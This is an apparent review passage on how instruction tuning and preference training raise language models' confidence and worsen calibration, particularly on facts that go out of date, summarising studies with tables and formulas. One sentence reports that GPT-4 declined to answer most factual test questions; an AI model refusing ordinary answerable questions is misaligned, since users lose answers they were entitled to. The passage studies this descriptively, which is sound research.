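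RLHF increased strengtheners even though raters preferred plain text to them, probably because most of the prompts asked for some expression of certainty or uncertainty. A model that has to choose one would score higher with a strengthener than with an expression of doubt, at least under a reward model like OpenAssistant's. The nine assistants used such phrases in only about 5% of their answers to ordinary prompts. A penalty on doubt would explain both results, without any reward for added certainty.

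Raising the temperature to its maximum did not remove the RLHF models' preference for strengtheners. This is weak evidence about the cause of the preference, because a higher temperature brings the probabilities of two options closer together but never changes which one is more likely.

Models also state higher confidence after preference training. Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 10 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and five other tests. They compared an instruction-tuned Llama3-8B with a version further trained with RLHF, and Tulu-2-7B with a version further trained with DPO. The instruction-tuned models gave a range of scores, while the later versions mostly gave scores near 10. Both comparisons start from instruction-tuned models, so they isolate the effect of preference training better than the LLaMA-2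 comparison does.

Higher confidence scores are not necessarily worse calibrated, since a model may also answer more questions correctly after training. The six tests cover everyday knowledge, arithmetic, counting, science, professional knowledge and common misconceptions. None of them separates facts that change, such as who coaches a team, from stable ones, such as a country's capital, so they cannot show whether a model's confidence rises equally for both.

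### How readers act on the wording

People understand expressions of uncertainty in a fairly orderly way. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 participants gave numerical values to 14 such expressions in statements that nobody could verify. On average, they gave higher values to more confident expressions. But understanding an expression is different from deciding whether to check an answer.

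Zhou and colleagues tested that decision with a game in which an assistant answered questions about obscure capital cities. They showed 25 participants only the opening of each answer, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the assistant or look the answer up later. Participants relied on plain openings 86.3% of the time, on strengtheners 89.4% and on weakeners 9.5%. A plain statement had nearly the same effect as an explicit claim of certainty. If preference training teaches a model to leave out the warning, the fan may therefore trust the old name even if the model never says "I'm certain it's Varga".

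Milder hedges had less predictable effects. Participants relied on answers that began with "Maybe it's" 16% of the time, "I think it's" 44%, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% and "I believe it's" 64%. Each percentage is based on about 25 judgements, so small differences between phrases mean little.

In a longer version of the game, new groups of 25 played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had decided well. Participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking it up. When Marvin used strengtheners only for right answers and weakeners only for wrong ones, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. Another group saw five wrong answers with strengtheners during the first 20 rounds. They made the right decision in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the remaining 30, although Marvin's wording was reliable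 by then. A third group, which instead saw five right answers with weakeners, made the right decision in 66% of the early rounds but recovered to 98%, which suggests that unnecessary doubt did less lasting damage than false confidence.

Zhou and colleagues invented all of Marvin's errors by replacing the capital with the country's largest other city, and they picked questions that participants were unlikely to know the answer to. An outdated answer could be harder to catch. The fan may remember Varga from last season, so the name sounds right to him, and he doesn't find out straight afterwards that he should have looked it up, as players of the game did. The experiment did not test whether outdated answers are harder to catch, and its participants all lived in the United States.

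### A caveat with a date

None of these experiments tested a caveat such as "as of my last update". Zhou and colleagues showed participants phrases that express different degrees of certainty without giving a date, Fein and colleagues used one undated hedge, and Leng and colleagues used numbers. Their results do not establish how raters or reward models would treat a dated answer.

A reward model's general penalty on hedging could well extend to an answer such as "As of my last update in March, the head coach was Varga". Compared with "The head coach is Varga", it sounds less final, delays the name and implies that the reader may need to look elsewhere. Some evidence suggests that reward models treat different hedges alike. Fein and colleagues found a pattern in the models' internal activity that separated the one hedge they tested from a plain statement. Removing that pattern changed some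 of the models' choices among ordinary answers in another benchmark. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty of both answers in 257 such cases, and the newly preferred answers averaged 3.29 out of 10, against 2.40 for the old choices. The penalty therefore extends beyond the exact phrase, but such a modest difference does not show that it covers every kind of caveat.

There are also reasons to expect dated caveats to fare better. The second answer states without hedging that Varga had the job in March, which is still true in September, when the first answer is false. A rater who looks up the club in September could reject the first answer and accept the second, or mark both down for failing to name Lindqvist. In April the same rater might have thought the date unnecessary.

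Researchers could test this by scoring the same pair of wordings for many coaches and many capitals, to see whether including the date lowers the score less for coaches than for capitals.

The test would also need a third version with extra words but no date, such as "In answer to your question about the club, the head coach is Varga". Without it, a penalty for length could be mistaken for a penalty for the date. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalize long answers to mathematics problems, even correct ones. Those answers were nearly three times as long as the originals, so a few extra words may not matter.

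## Calibration before and after feedback training

If raters and reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt, a tuned model should be more confident than its accuracy justifies. The studies that test this use questions about general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics, with a fixed answer key. None of them compares facts that change with facts that don't, so their results concern the effect of tuning on confidence in general.

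### The first comparisons

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), a measure that later studies still use. They showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true, and recorded the probability the model assigned to "True". P(True) is a form of token confidence, although the model has to judge an answer to produce it. They also found that their RLHF model's poor calibration largely disappeared at a higher temperature.

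The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) includes two calibration plots, one for the base model and one for the model after post-training (all training applied to the base model). Each plot shows the share of correct answers at each level of confidence, and a calibrated model's points fall on the diagonal. The base model's points were close to the diagonal, while the post-trained model's were farther from it. The plots don't show which step of post-training caused the change.

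In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues partly worked around the problem by asking RLHF models to state their confidence. The stated figures could be better calibrated than the models' token probabilities.

### Recent base and tuned models

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared seven open base models with their official tuned versions on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

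| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

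Accuracy moved by three points at most, so the rise in ECE must come from confidence. The tuned Gemma-3-27B was right 47.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.48. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 96%. Hu and colleagues measured the Gemma models' average confidence directly on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and found that it rose from around 40% to over 90%.

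Part of the effect could come from the chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from a tuned model's own. Base models answer without one. To separate the template's effect from that of tuning, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, also ran the tuned models without the template. They tested six pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the tuned models without the template and 0.220 with it. Tuning the weights therefore accounted for about five sixths of the rise, and the template for the rest.

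Calibration worsened in all six models after feedback training, but by very different amounts. The expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 0.057 to 0.109, and that of Gemma 3 4B rose from 0.062 to 0.421. ECE also depends on the difficulty of the test. The tuned Gemma 27B model had an ECE of 0.25 on MMLU and 0.48 on the harder MMLU-Pro, probably because it answered 74% of the MMLU questions correctly, and a model that is nearly always certain cannot be very overconfident when it is mostly right.

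A developer can correct a model's inflated confidence if that confidence still tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Mapping from Meaning* that this ranking was also worse in the chat version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 than in the base version. They sampled 12 answers per question from each version and measured uncertainty by how much the answers varied in meaning. They tested the models on two sets of factual questions. The AUROC, which measures the ranking, was 0.875 for the base model and 0.792 for the chat model on TriviaQA, and 0.778 and 0.681 on Natural Questions.

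The chat model was also more sensitive to the wording of a question. When Cox and colleagues spread the 12 samples over six paraphrases, its AUROC rose to 0.836 and 0.731, recovering about half of the loss, while the base model barely improved. This method doesn't require access to the weights, but it does require writing the paraphrases and generating the samples.

Free-form answers pose a problem of measurement here, because tuned models tend to write more. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, describe a model that is certain of its answer but adds different supporting facts each time. Few of its responses entail one another, so a measure based on their meaning would report high uncertainty. Some of the chat model's lower AUROC could have this cause. The proposed solution is to choose a loss $\ell$ that counts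 only the differences a user cares about, and to define the model's uncertainty about a question $x$ as the smallest loss it can expect by its own probabilities:

$$R(x) = \min_{y'} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\, \ell(y', y)$$

Suppose eight of ten sampled answers name Wellington as the capital of New Zealand and two name Auckland, and the loss is 1 for the wrong city and 0 otherwise. Wellington has the lower expected loss, 0.2. The model is calibrated if it gets 20% of all questions with an expected loss of 0.2 wrong, regardless of what else its answers contain.

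### Blending the base and tuned weights

Hu and colleagues also tested a remedy that requires no further training. A base model and its tuned version have the same architecture, so one can mix their weights number by number. In the simplest form,

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

where $\lambda = 0$ gives back the base model and $\lambda = 1$ the tuned one. The main results use a variant that moves along an arc instead of a straight line.

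Some blends beat the tuned model on both accuracy and calibration. With $\lambda$ at 0.7, a blend of Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.0% on GPQA, against 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the tuned one. Its ECE was 0.065, down from 0.320. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, a $\lambda$ of 0.9 cut the ECE from 0.198 to 0.074 and left accuracy slightly above the tuned model's. For the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, the best blends gained more than four points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro. Adjusting the temperature could not produce these accuracy gains.

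The best $\lambda$ varies from test to test, although Hu and colleagues report that 0.5 works well as a default. Blends with more of the base model lost some of the benefits of tuning, following instructions less well and producing more toxic text. Making a blend also requires access to both sets of weights. Because the method treats post-training as a single block, its success does not show which step inflated confidence.

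### Which step raises confidence

Zhu and colleagues followed one model, LLaMA-7B, through instruction tuning and then RLHF. They measured token confidence on three tasks: continuing ordinary text, producing the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and choosing the letter of an MMLU answer. Instruction tuning generally raised the expected calibration error, and each pass through the data raised it further. RLHF then made no significant difference, even after three passes.

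Tuning on Alpaca, a set of answers that an OpenAI model wrote from 175 seed tasks, harmed calibration more than tuning on conversations written by OpenAssistant's volunteers. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because the volunteers' text was more varied. The tuning method also affected calibration. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, the expected calibration error (ECE) barely grew with further passes over the data.

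That last result weakens the finding about RLHF, because Zhu and colleagues also used LoRA for the RLHF stage, where it may have limited the harm as it did in instruction tuning. GPT-4 rather than people had ranked the answers used to train the reward model, so any human preference for plain statements could influence training only if GPT-4 imitated it.

There is better evidence that instruction tuning harms calibration. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three base models on example answers, without preference training. They used two training sets and tested each tuned model on two translated sets of MMLU-type questions, one in 29 languages and one in 42. ECE rose in ten of the twelve comparisons. The worst case was Gemma2-2B on the 42-language test, where ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.317 while accuracy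 rose from 32.6% to 37.2%.

Confidence also rose in languages absent from the tuning data. In Yoruba, it rose with no change in accuracy. Training on some questions can therefore make a model more confident in its answers to others, even when it has learned nothing new about them.

Huang and colleagues used label smoothing to reduce the problem. The training target normally gives the example answer a probability of 1. With a smoothing rate of 0.1 and four possible answers, it gives the example answer 0.925 and each of the others 0.025, so log loss penalizes a model for being completely certain. In the Gemma2-2B case above, smoothing reduced the ECE to 0.044 and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Smoothing lowered the ECE in all twelve comparisons.

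Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, reach what looks like the opposite verdict. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same questions: supervised training on good answers, DPO, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to a question against one another. For multiple-choice and yes/no tests they took confidence from the probabilities of the options. For open questions they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and took the probability of "Yes" as a share of "Yes" and "No" together. The averages over seven tests were:

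| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After supervised training | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that supervised training improves calibration and that GRPO and DPO degrade it. The table supports the first claim, but it supports the second only when GRPO and DPO are compared with the supervised copy of the model, since both methods lowered the ECE. DPO did lower the AUROC, but the drop comes almost entirely from one school mathematics test. The average over the other six tests went from 0.812 to 0.811.

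The starting model had also already gone through GRPO as the last stage of its developer's training, and it was badly overconfident before the experiment began. On BoolQ, a yes/no reading test, nine tenths of its answers had a confidence that rounds to 1.000, although their accuracy ranged from 65% to nearly 100%. The experiment can therefore show the effect of further training of this kind, but not the effect of the first round.

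### Why right-or-wrong rewards push confidence to the ends

The theoretical argument in *Know When You're Wrong* is sound even where the averages do not support it. It applies when a model is asked whether each answer in a group is correct but cannot distinguish between the answers. Supervised training on the correct labels uses log loss. If a share $p$ of the answers are right, this loss is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of exactly $p$.

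GRPO paid 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. "Yes" then earns $p$ on average and "No" earns $1-p$, a difference of $2p-1$. By the formula for the tuned model, the log-odds of "Yes" should change by

$$\frac{2p-1}{\beta}$$

and Xie and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.001. At a $p$ of 0.51 the log-odds should rise by 20, enough to turn an even chance into near-certainty. At 0.49 they should fall by 20. The optimum is a switch that flips at 50%, and a barely probable answer ends up with the same confidence as a sure one.

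DPO has much the same effect. If "Yes" is the preferred verdict in a share $p$ of the pairs, the reward gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Dividing this gap by a $\beta$ of 0.05 multiplies it by 20, so a $p$ of 0.6 raises a 50% probability of "Yes" to 99.97%. These values hold at the optimum, which 1,600 training steps may not reach.

The results on TriviaQA come close to the prediction. Xie and colleagues sorted each model's answers by confidence and cut them into ten equal groups. The three groups around the middle look like this:

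| | Fourth group: right / confidence | Fifth group: right / confidence | Sixth group: right / confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34% / 0.98 | 45% / 1.00 | 59% / 1.00 |
| After supervised training | 23% / 0.31 | 44% / 0.46 | 64% / 0.64 |
| After GRPO | 30% / 0.00 | 44% / 0.01 | 67% / 0.96 |
| After DPO | 27% / 0.00 | 42% / 0.29 | 62% / 1.00 |

The starting model was nearly certain of answers that were right a third of the time. After training with GRPO or DPO, it switched to high confidence at about 50% accuracy, the threshold set by the reward. This change also explains why the expected calibration error (ECE) fell. Xie and colleagues attribute the fall to higher accuracy, but accuracy on TriviaQA stayed between 53% and 55%, while the ECE dropped from 0.255 to 0.191 with GRPO and 0.172 with DPO.

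Xie and colleagues built a system that looked up reference text whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. With the starting model, the system looked up text for 25% to 31% of questions at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so users could barely adjust its level of caution. With the supervised copy, the share ranged from under 2% to over 80% depending on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, the system looked up text for 58% of questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain it would have got from doing so for all of them.

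### How far the two verdicts conflict

The studies use "supervised training" to mean different things. Zhu and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, trained base models to imitate assistant-style answers to all sorts of requests, then tested them on other material. The Qwen model was trained on questions from the training portions of the same tests used to evaluate it, and on labelled examples of its own right and wrong answers. By the proper-scoring argument, this second kind of training should make a model calibrated on those tests, but training it to imitate someone else's fluent answers may not.

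| | Zhu and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | one base model | three base models | a tuned model |
| Supervised data | general assistant answers | general assistant answers | questions like those in the tests, with verdicts on the model's own answers |
| ECE after supervised training | higher, with exceptions | higher in 10 of 12 cases | much lower |
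| Source of feedback | rankings by GPT-4 | none | an answer key |
| ECE after feedback training | about the same | not tested | slightly lower |

On this reading the results are compatible. Learning to write like an assistant is enough to make a base model overconfident, and training on labelled right and wrong answers can repair a tuned model's calibration. The repair needs some care, because the choice of training solutions affects accuracy. When Xie and colleagues tuned the model on the worked solutions that come with GSM8K, the school mathematics test, its accuracy on the test fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. Tuning it on correct solutions it had written itself raised accuracy to 94.6%.

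The added effect of human preferences is still unclear, because neither of the studies that trained on feedback used human comparisons. It may also depend on which kind of confidence is measured. Zhu and colleagues found that RLHF did no extra harm to token confidence, whereas Leng and colleagues found that stated confidence rose. Both findings could be right, since instruction tuning may do most of the damage to token probabilities and preference training may do most of the damage to stated confidence.

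The DPO data in the Qwen experiment is a further obstacle, because the rejected answer to open questions in trivia and mathematics was an empty string. Those pairs train a model to prefer any answer to none, so they provide little evidence of what happens when people choose between a plain answer and a hedged one.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six pairs of base and tuned models, measuring confidence with P(True), a stated percentage and a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The base models had an average ECE of 0.10 for P(True), 0.39 for percentages and 0.34 for phrases. In the tuned models with the chat template, the averages were 0.29, 0.61 and 0.50. Tuning worsened average calibration on all three measures, and stated confidence was less well calibrated than P(True) both before and after tuning. Tian and colleagues,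 by contrast, found that stated confidence can be the better guide.

The set-up accounts for part of this. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of a question's four options in turn as the answer and asked the model for its confidence in each. Only a quarter of these answers are right, so a model that replies "90%" every time has an ECE of 0.65. The tuned models came fairly close to this. When the options were presented as the model's own answers, its four confidences for a question added up to between about 200% and 315%, depending on the method. Stated confidence could look better calibrated in a test of only the model's preferred answer.

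The same experiment put the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. Confidence in the answer was higher when it was in the assistant's turn, by 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. For GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, the gaps were 8, 11 and 22 points.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a reason to believe it. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would instead have favoured the user's version. The model would not have chosen most of the options itself, so the bias depends on where an answer appears in the conversation and does not require the model to have produced it. The percentage test also changed "your answer" to "the answer" between versions, which may have contributed to the gap. The gap varied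 in size, and for Llama 3.1 70B it was only two or three points in the tests that used percentages and phrases.

This suggests an easy remedy, which is to copy the model's answer into a new user message and ask there how likely it is to be right. On MMLU, this lowered the average ECE by 0.10 with P(True) and by 0.26 with phrases. It helped less on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the reductions were 0.07 and 0.08. The remedy doesn't help a user who sees only the original answer, because it changes the rating but not the answer's wording.

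### Tuned models with small errors

Some tuned models are better calibrated than their base versions. Huang and colleagues found that Mistral-7B's ECE on the 29-language test fell from 0.150 to 0.132 with one training set and to 0.129 with the other, while accuracy rose by four to seven points. Zhu and colleagues also found better calibration on MMLU after one pass through the OpenAssistant conversations, but further passes undid the improvement. The initial gain may have come from the model learning to follow the format of the questions.

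Other tuned models are well calibrated on some tests, but were not compared with a base model. Xie and colleagues found that the tuned GLM-4-9B had an ECE between 0.016 and 0.037 on three multiple-choice and yes/no tests. It answered 82% to 88% of those questions correctly, so its ECE would have been 0.12 to 0.18 if it had always been fully certain. Its confidence therefore followed its accuracy on those tests. On TriviaQA, where it had to produce an answer and then judge it, its ECE was 0.315.

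Larger models usually have lower calibration errors, partly because they are right more often. Between the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, the average ECE in the same tests fell by 9.7 points and accuracy rose by 9.7 points. Qwen3-30B had an ECE of 0.026 on school mathematics, where it solved 96% of the problems. A model with the same accuracy that gave every answer 100% confidence would have had an ECE of 0.036, so the low ECE is little evidence that Qwen3-30B can lower its confidence when it is likely to be wrong.

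### GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6

Developers of the leading commercial models rarely release base versions, so outsiders can measure only the released models. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to state their confidence as a percentage, once after reading a question and again after answering it. The paper calls this "temporal" confidence, which refers to the timing of the two requests, not to outdated facts.

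| | ECE before answering | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic puzzles | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

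Claude's expected calibration error (ECE) on trivia is low for a tuned model that states its confidence in words. GPT-5.4's is more than twice as high, so two extensively tuned assistants can differ greatly in calibration on the same questions. Neither model's stated confidence separated correct trivia answers from incorrect ones especially well.

Answering first helped most in mathematics. It changed almost nothing on trivia, where there is little to work out, and it made Claude more overconfident on logic puzzles. Kale limited each answer to 450 tokens, which may have cut off some longer solutions and made the models look worse on puzzles and mathematics than they are.

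Two annotators also sorted 200 wrong answers by cause. Stated confidence was highest for invented facts, averaging 84% before answering and 76% after. This comparison is partly circular because the annotators counted only confidently presented fabrications as invented facts and classified openly hedged answers as gaps in knowledge.

Translating the questions into Marathi, an Indian language, changed the ECE by at most about 0.05. Calibration was worse on 201 questions that native speakers wrote about local news, where the ECE before answering was 0.421 for GPT-5.4 and 0.378 for Claude. The AUROC was 0.521 and 0.558 respectively, barely better than chance. Marathi news outlets had covered all the events before the models' cutoffs. Kale warns that these questions differ from the translated ones in more than their local subject, but the result is consistent with models keeping their usual confidence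 on subjects that appear little in their training data.

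## Confidence on facts that change, in base and tuned models

Language models can be overconfident about outdated facts even without training on human feedback. Dhingra and colleagues called this problem "poor temporal calibration" in 2021. As a model ages, people increasingly ask it about a period its training text does not cover, but its confidence may not fall accordingly.

### Questions about later years

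Dhingra and colleagues tested T5, a Google model trained to fill gaps in web text, without preference training. They wrote 86 unfinished sentences about future years, such as "In 2022, the Space Needle will be in" and "In 2022, the NBA All-Star Game will be in". Every answer was one of the 200 largest American cities or 249 countries, so the researchers could compute the entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy is near zero when almost all the probability is on one answer, and it rises as the probability spreads over more answers. Entropy should be low for the Space Needle in any year and higher for the All-Star Game, which moves every year.

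A version of T5 tuned to answer questions had low entropy, meaning high confidence, for every kind of sentence and every year. Two versions with further training on news from 2010 to 2018 became less certain about later years, and were least certain about the facts that change most often. One of them was trained with the year of each article, and its entropy for facts that rarely or never change stayed almost flat until 2022. This is weak evidence that ordinary training on text can make a model less certain about changeable facts, because the researchers picked the sentences by hand and entropy also depends on the number of possible answers. For example, there are more countries than cities with an American football team.

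A second test used questions that each model had answered correctly for 2018. Dhingra and colleagues changed the year in each question to later years, from 2019 through 2029, and recorded the probability of the 2018 answer. This probability fell for all the models. For the model trained with dates, it fell faster for facts that had had several answers between 2010 and 2020.

The questions in both tests included the year, but the football fan's question does not. A model with fixed weights gives the same probabilities for the same prompt on any date, so its confidence in "Varga" cannot fall between March and September unless the prompt shows that time has passed.

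Without such a clue, models tend to place the present near the end of their training data. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) estimated the year a model treats as current, both by asking for it directly and by inferring it from the model's verb tense. For tuned models, both estimates fell within a year of the post-training data cutoff. For 13 base models, the year inferred from tense differed from the cutoff of their original training data by an average of ten months.

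Further supervised training easily changed the year that models stated, but the year implied by their verb tenses matched the new target in only one of eight models. This suggests that an assistant could learn to give today's date correctly and still answer questions about the present as if it were an earlier date, though the experiment did not measure confidence in facts.

### The same answers three years later

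Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, measured how much calibration worsens when facts become outdated. They scored two question-answering systems trained on answers from 2018 against the answers for both 2018 and 2021. One was a T5 model that answered without retrieving any text, and the other, DPR, searched a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. Neither had any preference training. Of the 322 test questions, 157 had answers that changed between 2018 and 2021.

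When the answer key changed, T5's accuracy fell from 36.0% to 17.4%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.13 to 0.26. DPR's accuracy fell from 37.9% to 17.1%, and its ECE rose from 0.22 to 0.43. The systems gave the same answers with the same confidence under both keys, so the new key caused all of these changes. Models can therefore be overconfident in outdated facts without training on human feedback.

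The confidence scores came from a separate model that Zhang and Choi trained to predict whether an answer would be correct by the 2018 answer key. They set a confidence threshold so that 55% of the answers above it were correct by that key. By the 2021 key, only 27.2% of T5's answers above the threshold were correct, and 22.4% of DPR's. A developer who had tested the threshold in 2018 would have needed an updated answer key to notice the drop.

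GPT-4, which had preference training, declined to answer most of the same questions, so a tuned assistant can also err by declining too often.

### A discount for age

Zhang and Choi proposed lowering a system's confidence according to how long each fact is likely to last. They trained a small language model, BERT, on facts with known durations, and had it predict a probability for each of 13 durations. The adjusted confidence is

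$$c_m = c(q,a)\sum_{d \ge m} P(d \mid q,a)$$

where $c(q,a)$ is the original confidence in answer $a$ to question $q$, $m$ is the time between training and the question, and $P(d \mid q,a)$ is the predicted probability that the fact lasts for a time $d$. The sum is the probability that the fact lasts at least as long as the gap.

Suppose the original confidence in "Varga" is 0.8. The predictor gives his time in the job a 10% chance of lasting half a year, 25% for one year, 30% for two, 25% for four and 10% for ten. After one year, the chance that the fact lasts long enough is 90%, so the confidence becomes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. After three years, only the four-year and ten-year durations are long enough. Their combined chance is 35%, so the confidence falls to 0.28. If the fact were instead the name of a capital city, with a 99% chance of lasting three years, the confidence would be 0.79.

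Zhang and Choi compared this discount with two alternatives. One subtracted the same amount from every confidence score, with the amount set to match the discount's total reduction. The other used the 2021 answers to set confidence to zero wherever the answer had changed, which no real system could do.

| Adjustment | T5: ECE | T5: AUROC | DPR: ECE | DPR: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.766 | 0.433 | 0.629 |
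| Same amount subtracted everywhere | 0.180 | 0.757 | 0.259 | 0.627 |
| Discount by predicted duration | 0.131 | 0.765 | 0.235 | 0.654 |
| Zero where the answer had changed | 0.116 | 0.749 | 0.172 | 0.708 |

The discount cut the ECE by 51% for T5 and 46% for DPR. Much of that reduction did not depend on knowing which facts change, since subtracting the same amount from the confidence in every answer achieved nearly two thirds of it for T5 and almost nine tenths for DPR. The discount also did not change T5's AUROC, so T5's confidence became more realistic on average but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. One reason may be that the duration predictor is too coarse. Its best versions came within three years of the true duration for about 65% of facts, and the whole gap in this test was three years.

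T5's AUROC fell slightly even when perfect knowledge of which answers had changed was used to set its confidence in those answers to zero. That can happen only if some of the answers given zero confidence were right in 2021. The web text used to train T5 dates from April 2019, so it may have contained a few of the newer answers.

The discount also counts a fact's duration from the training date, although the fact may be much older. For example, the predictor estimated that an answer to when a volcano last erupted in Iceland would stand for ten years. The answer in 2018 was 2010, so the ten years would have run out in 2020, and a new eruption began in March 2021. The answer looked safe after a three-year gap only because the discount didn't count from 2010. The same problem would occur with a coach who had already held the job for years at the cutoff.

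Newer reference text improved calibration less than the discount did. When Zhang and Choi gave DPR a copy of Wikipedia from 2021, its accuracy rose only from 17.1% to 19.6%, and its ECE was still 0.370. They also used the duration predictor to decide when to search. If a fact had at least a 50% chance of having changed, they used DPR with the newer Wikipedia. Otherwise, they kept T5's answer from memory. This combination reached 20.5% accuracy while searching for fewer than half of the questions.

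Because the discount corrects only for age, a developer would have to correct separately for any confidence that preference training had added.

### Llama-2 before and after RLHF

*MULAN* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) is the closest published comparison of how tuning affects models' handling of stable and changeable facts. Its test has about 47,000 unfinished sentences, covering 12 kinds of fact with one permanent answer, such as a place of birth, and 13 kinds that can change, such as head coaches and heads of government. The paper compares three base models, each with about 7 billion parameters, with their tuned versions. Llama-2-Chat had been trained with RLHF, and Alpaca and Falcon-Instruct with instruction tuning.

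Fierro and colleagues defined confidence as the probability of the answer's first token. The first two columns below show the averages they published, and the last two are calculated from those averages.

| Model | One permanent answer | Changeable | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 27 | 1.15 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.88 | 0.79 | 9 | 0.67 |
| LLaMA | 0.41 | 0.27 | 14 | 0.63 |
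| Alpaca | 0.75 | 0.54 | 21 | 0.94 |
| Falcon | 0.37 | 0.19 | 18 | 0.92 |
| Falcon-Instruct | 0.48 | 0.28 | 20 | 0.86 |

All three tuned models were more confident than their base versions on both kinds of fact. Only the RLHF model came close to being equally confident on both. Its confidence in changeable facts rose from 0.28 to 0.79, and the gap between the two kinds shrank from 27 points to 9. The gap in points grew slightly in the other two pairs.

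Llama-2-Chat's answers to the changeable questions improved much less than its confidence rose. Fierro and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct ones. The score on changeable facts rose from 26.6 for the base model to 32.1 for Llama-2-Chat, while the score on permanent facts fell from 59.1 to 56.4. The base model's confidence was roughly in line with its scores on both kinds of fact, but Llama-2-Chat's was about 32 points above its score on permanent facts and 47 points above it on changeable ones. These differences are only a rough guide to calibration, because word overlap is an imperfect measure of accuracy and confidence was measured only on the first token of each answer.

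### Comparison with a uniform bonus

A uniform bonus for assurance, as in the earlier example of plain answers and caveats, would multiply the odds by the same factor for both kinds of fact. Confidence in permanent facts rose from 0.55 to 0.88, a sixfold increase in the odds. The same increase for changeable facts would have raised confidence from 0.28 to 0.70 and narrowed the gap from 27 points to 18. Confidence in changeable facts actually rose to 0.79, an almost tenfold increase in the odds, which narrowed the gap to 9 points. On this reading, a uniform bonus explains about half of the narrowing, and something else further raised the model's confidence in facts that change.

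The averages are not enough to settle this, however, because they don't show how confidence varies from fact to fact. Suppose half of the permanent facts start at a confidence of 0.20 and the other half at 0.90, for an average of 0.55, while every changeable fact starts at 0.28. Multiplying all the odds by 13.3 raises the permanent average to 0.88 and the changeable one to 0.84. The log-odds gap between the averages falls from 1.15 to 0.35, even though the log-odds of every fact rose by the same amount. If the changeable facts varied more than the permanent ones, the same uniform increase could instead widen the gap between the averages.

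Researchers could answer the question by calculating the change in log-odds for each fact separately. The bonus in the theoretical argument also applied to wording, such as leaving out "as of March", but MULAN measures the probability of an answer's first token.

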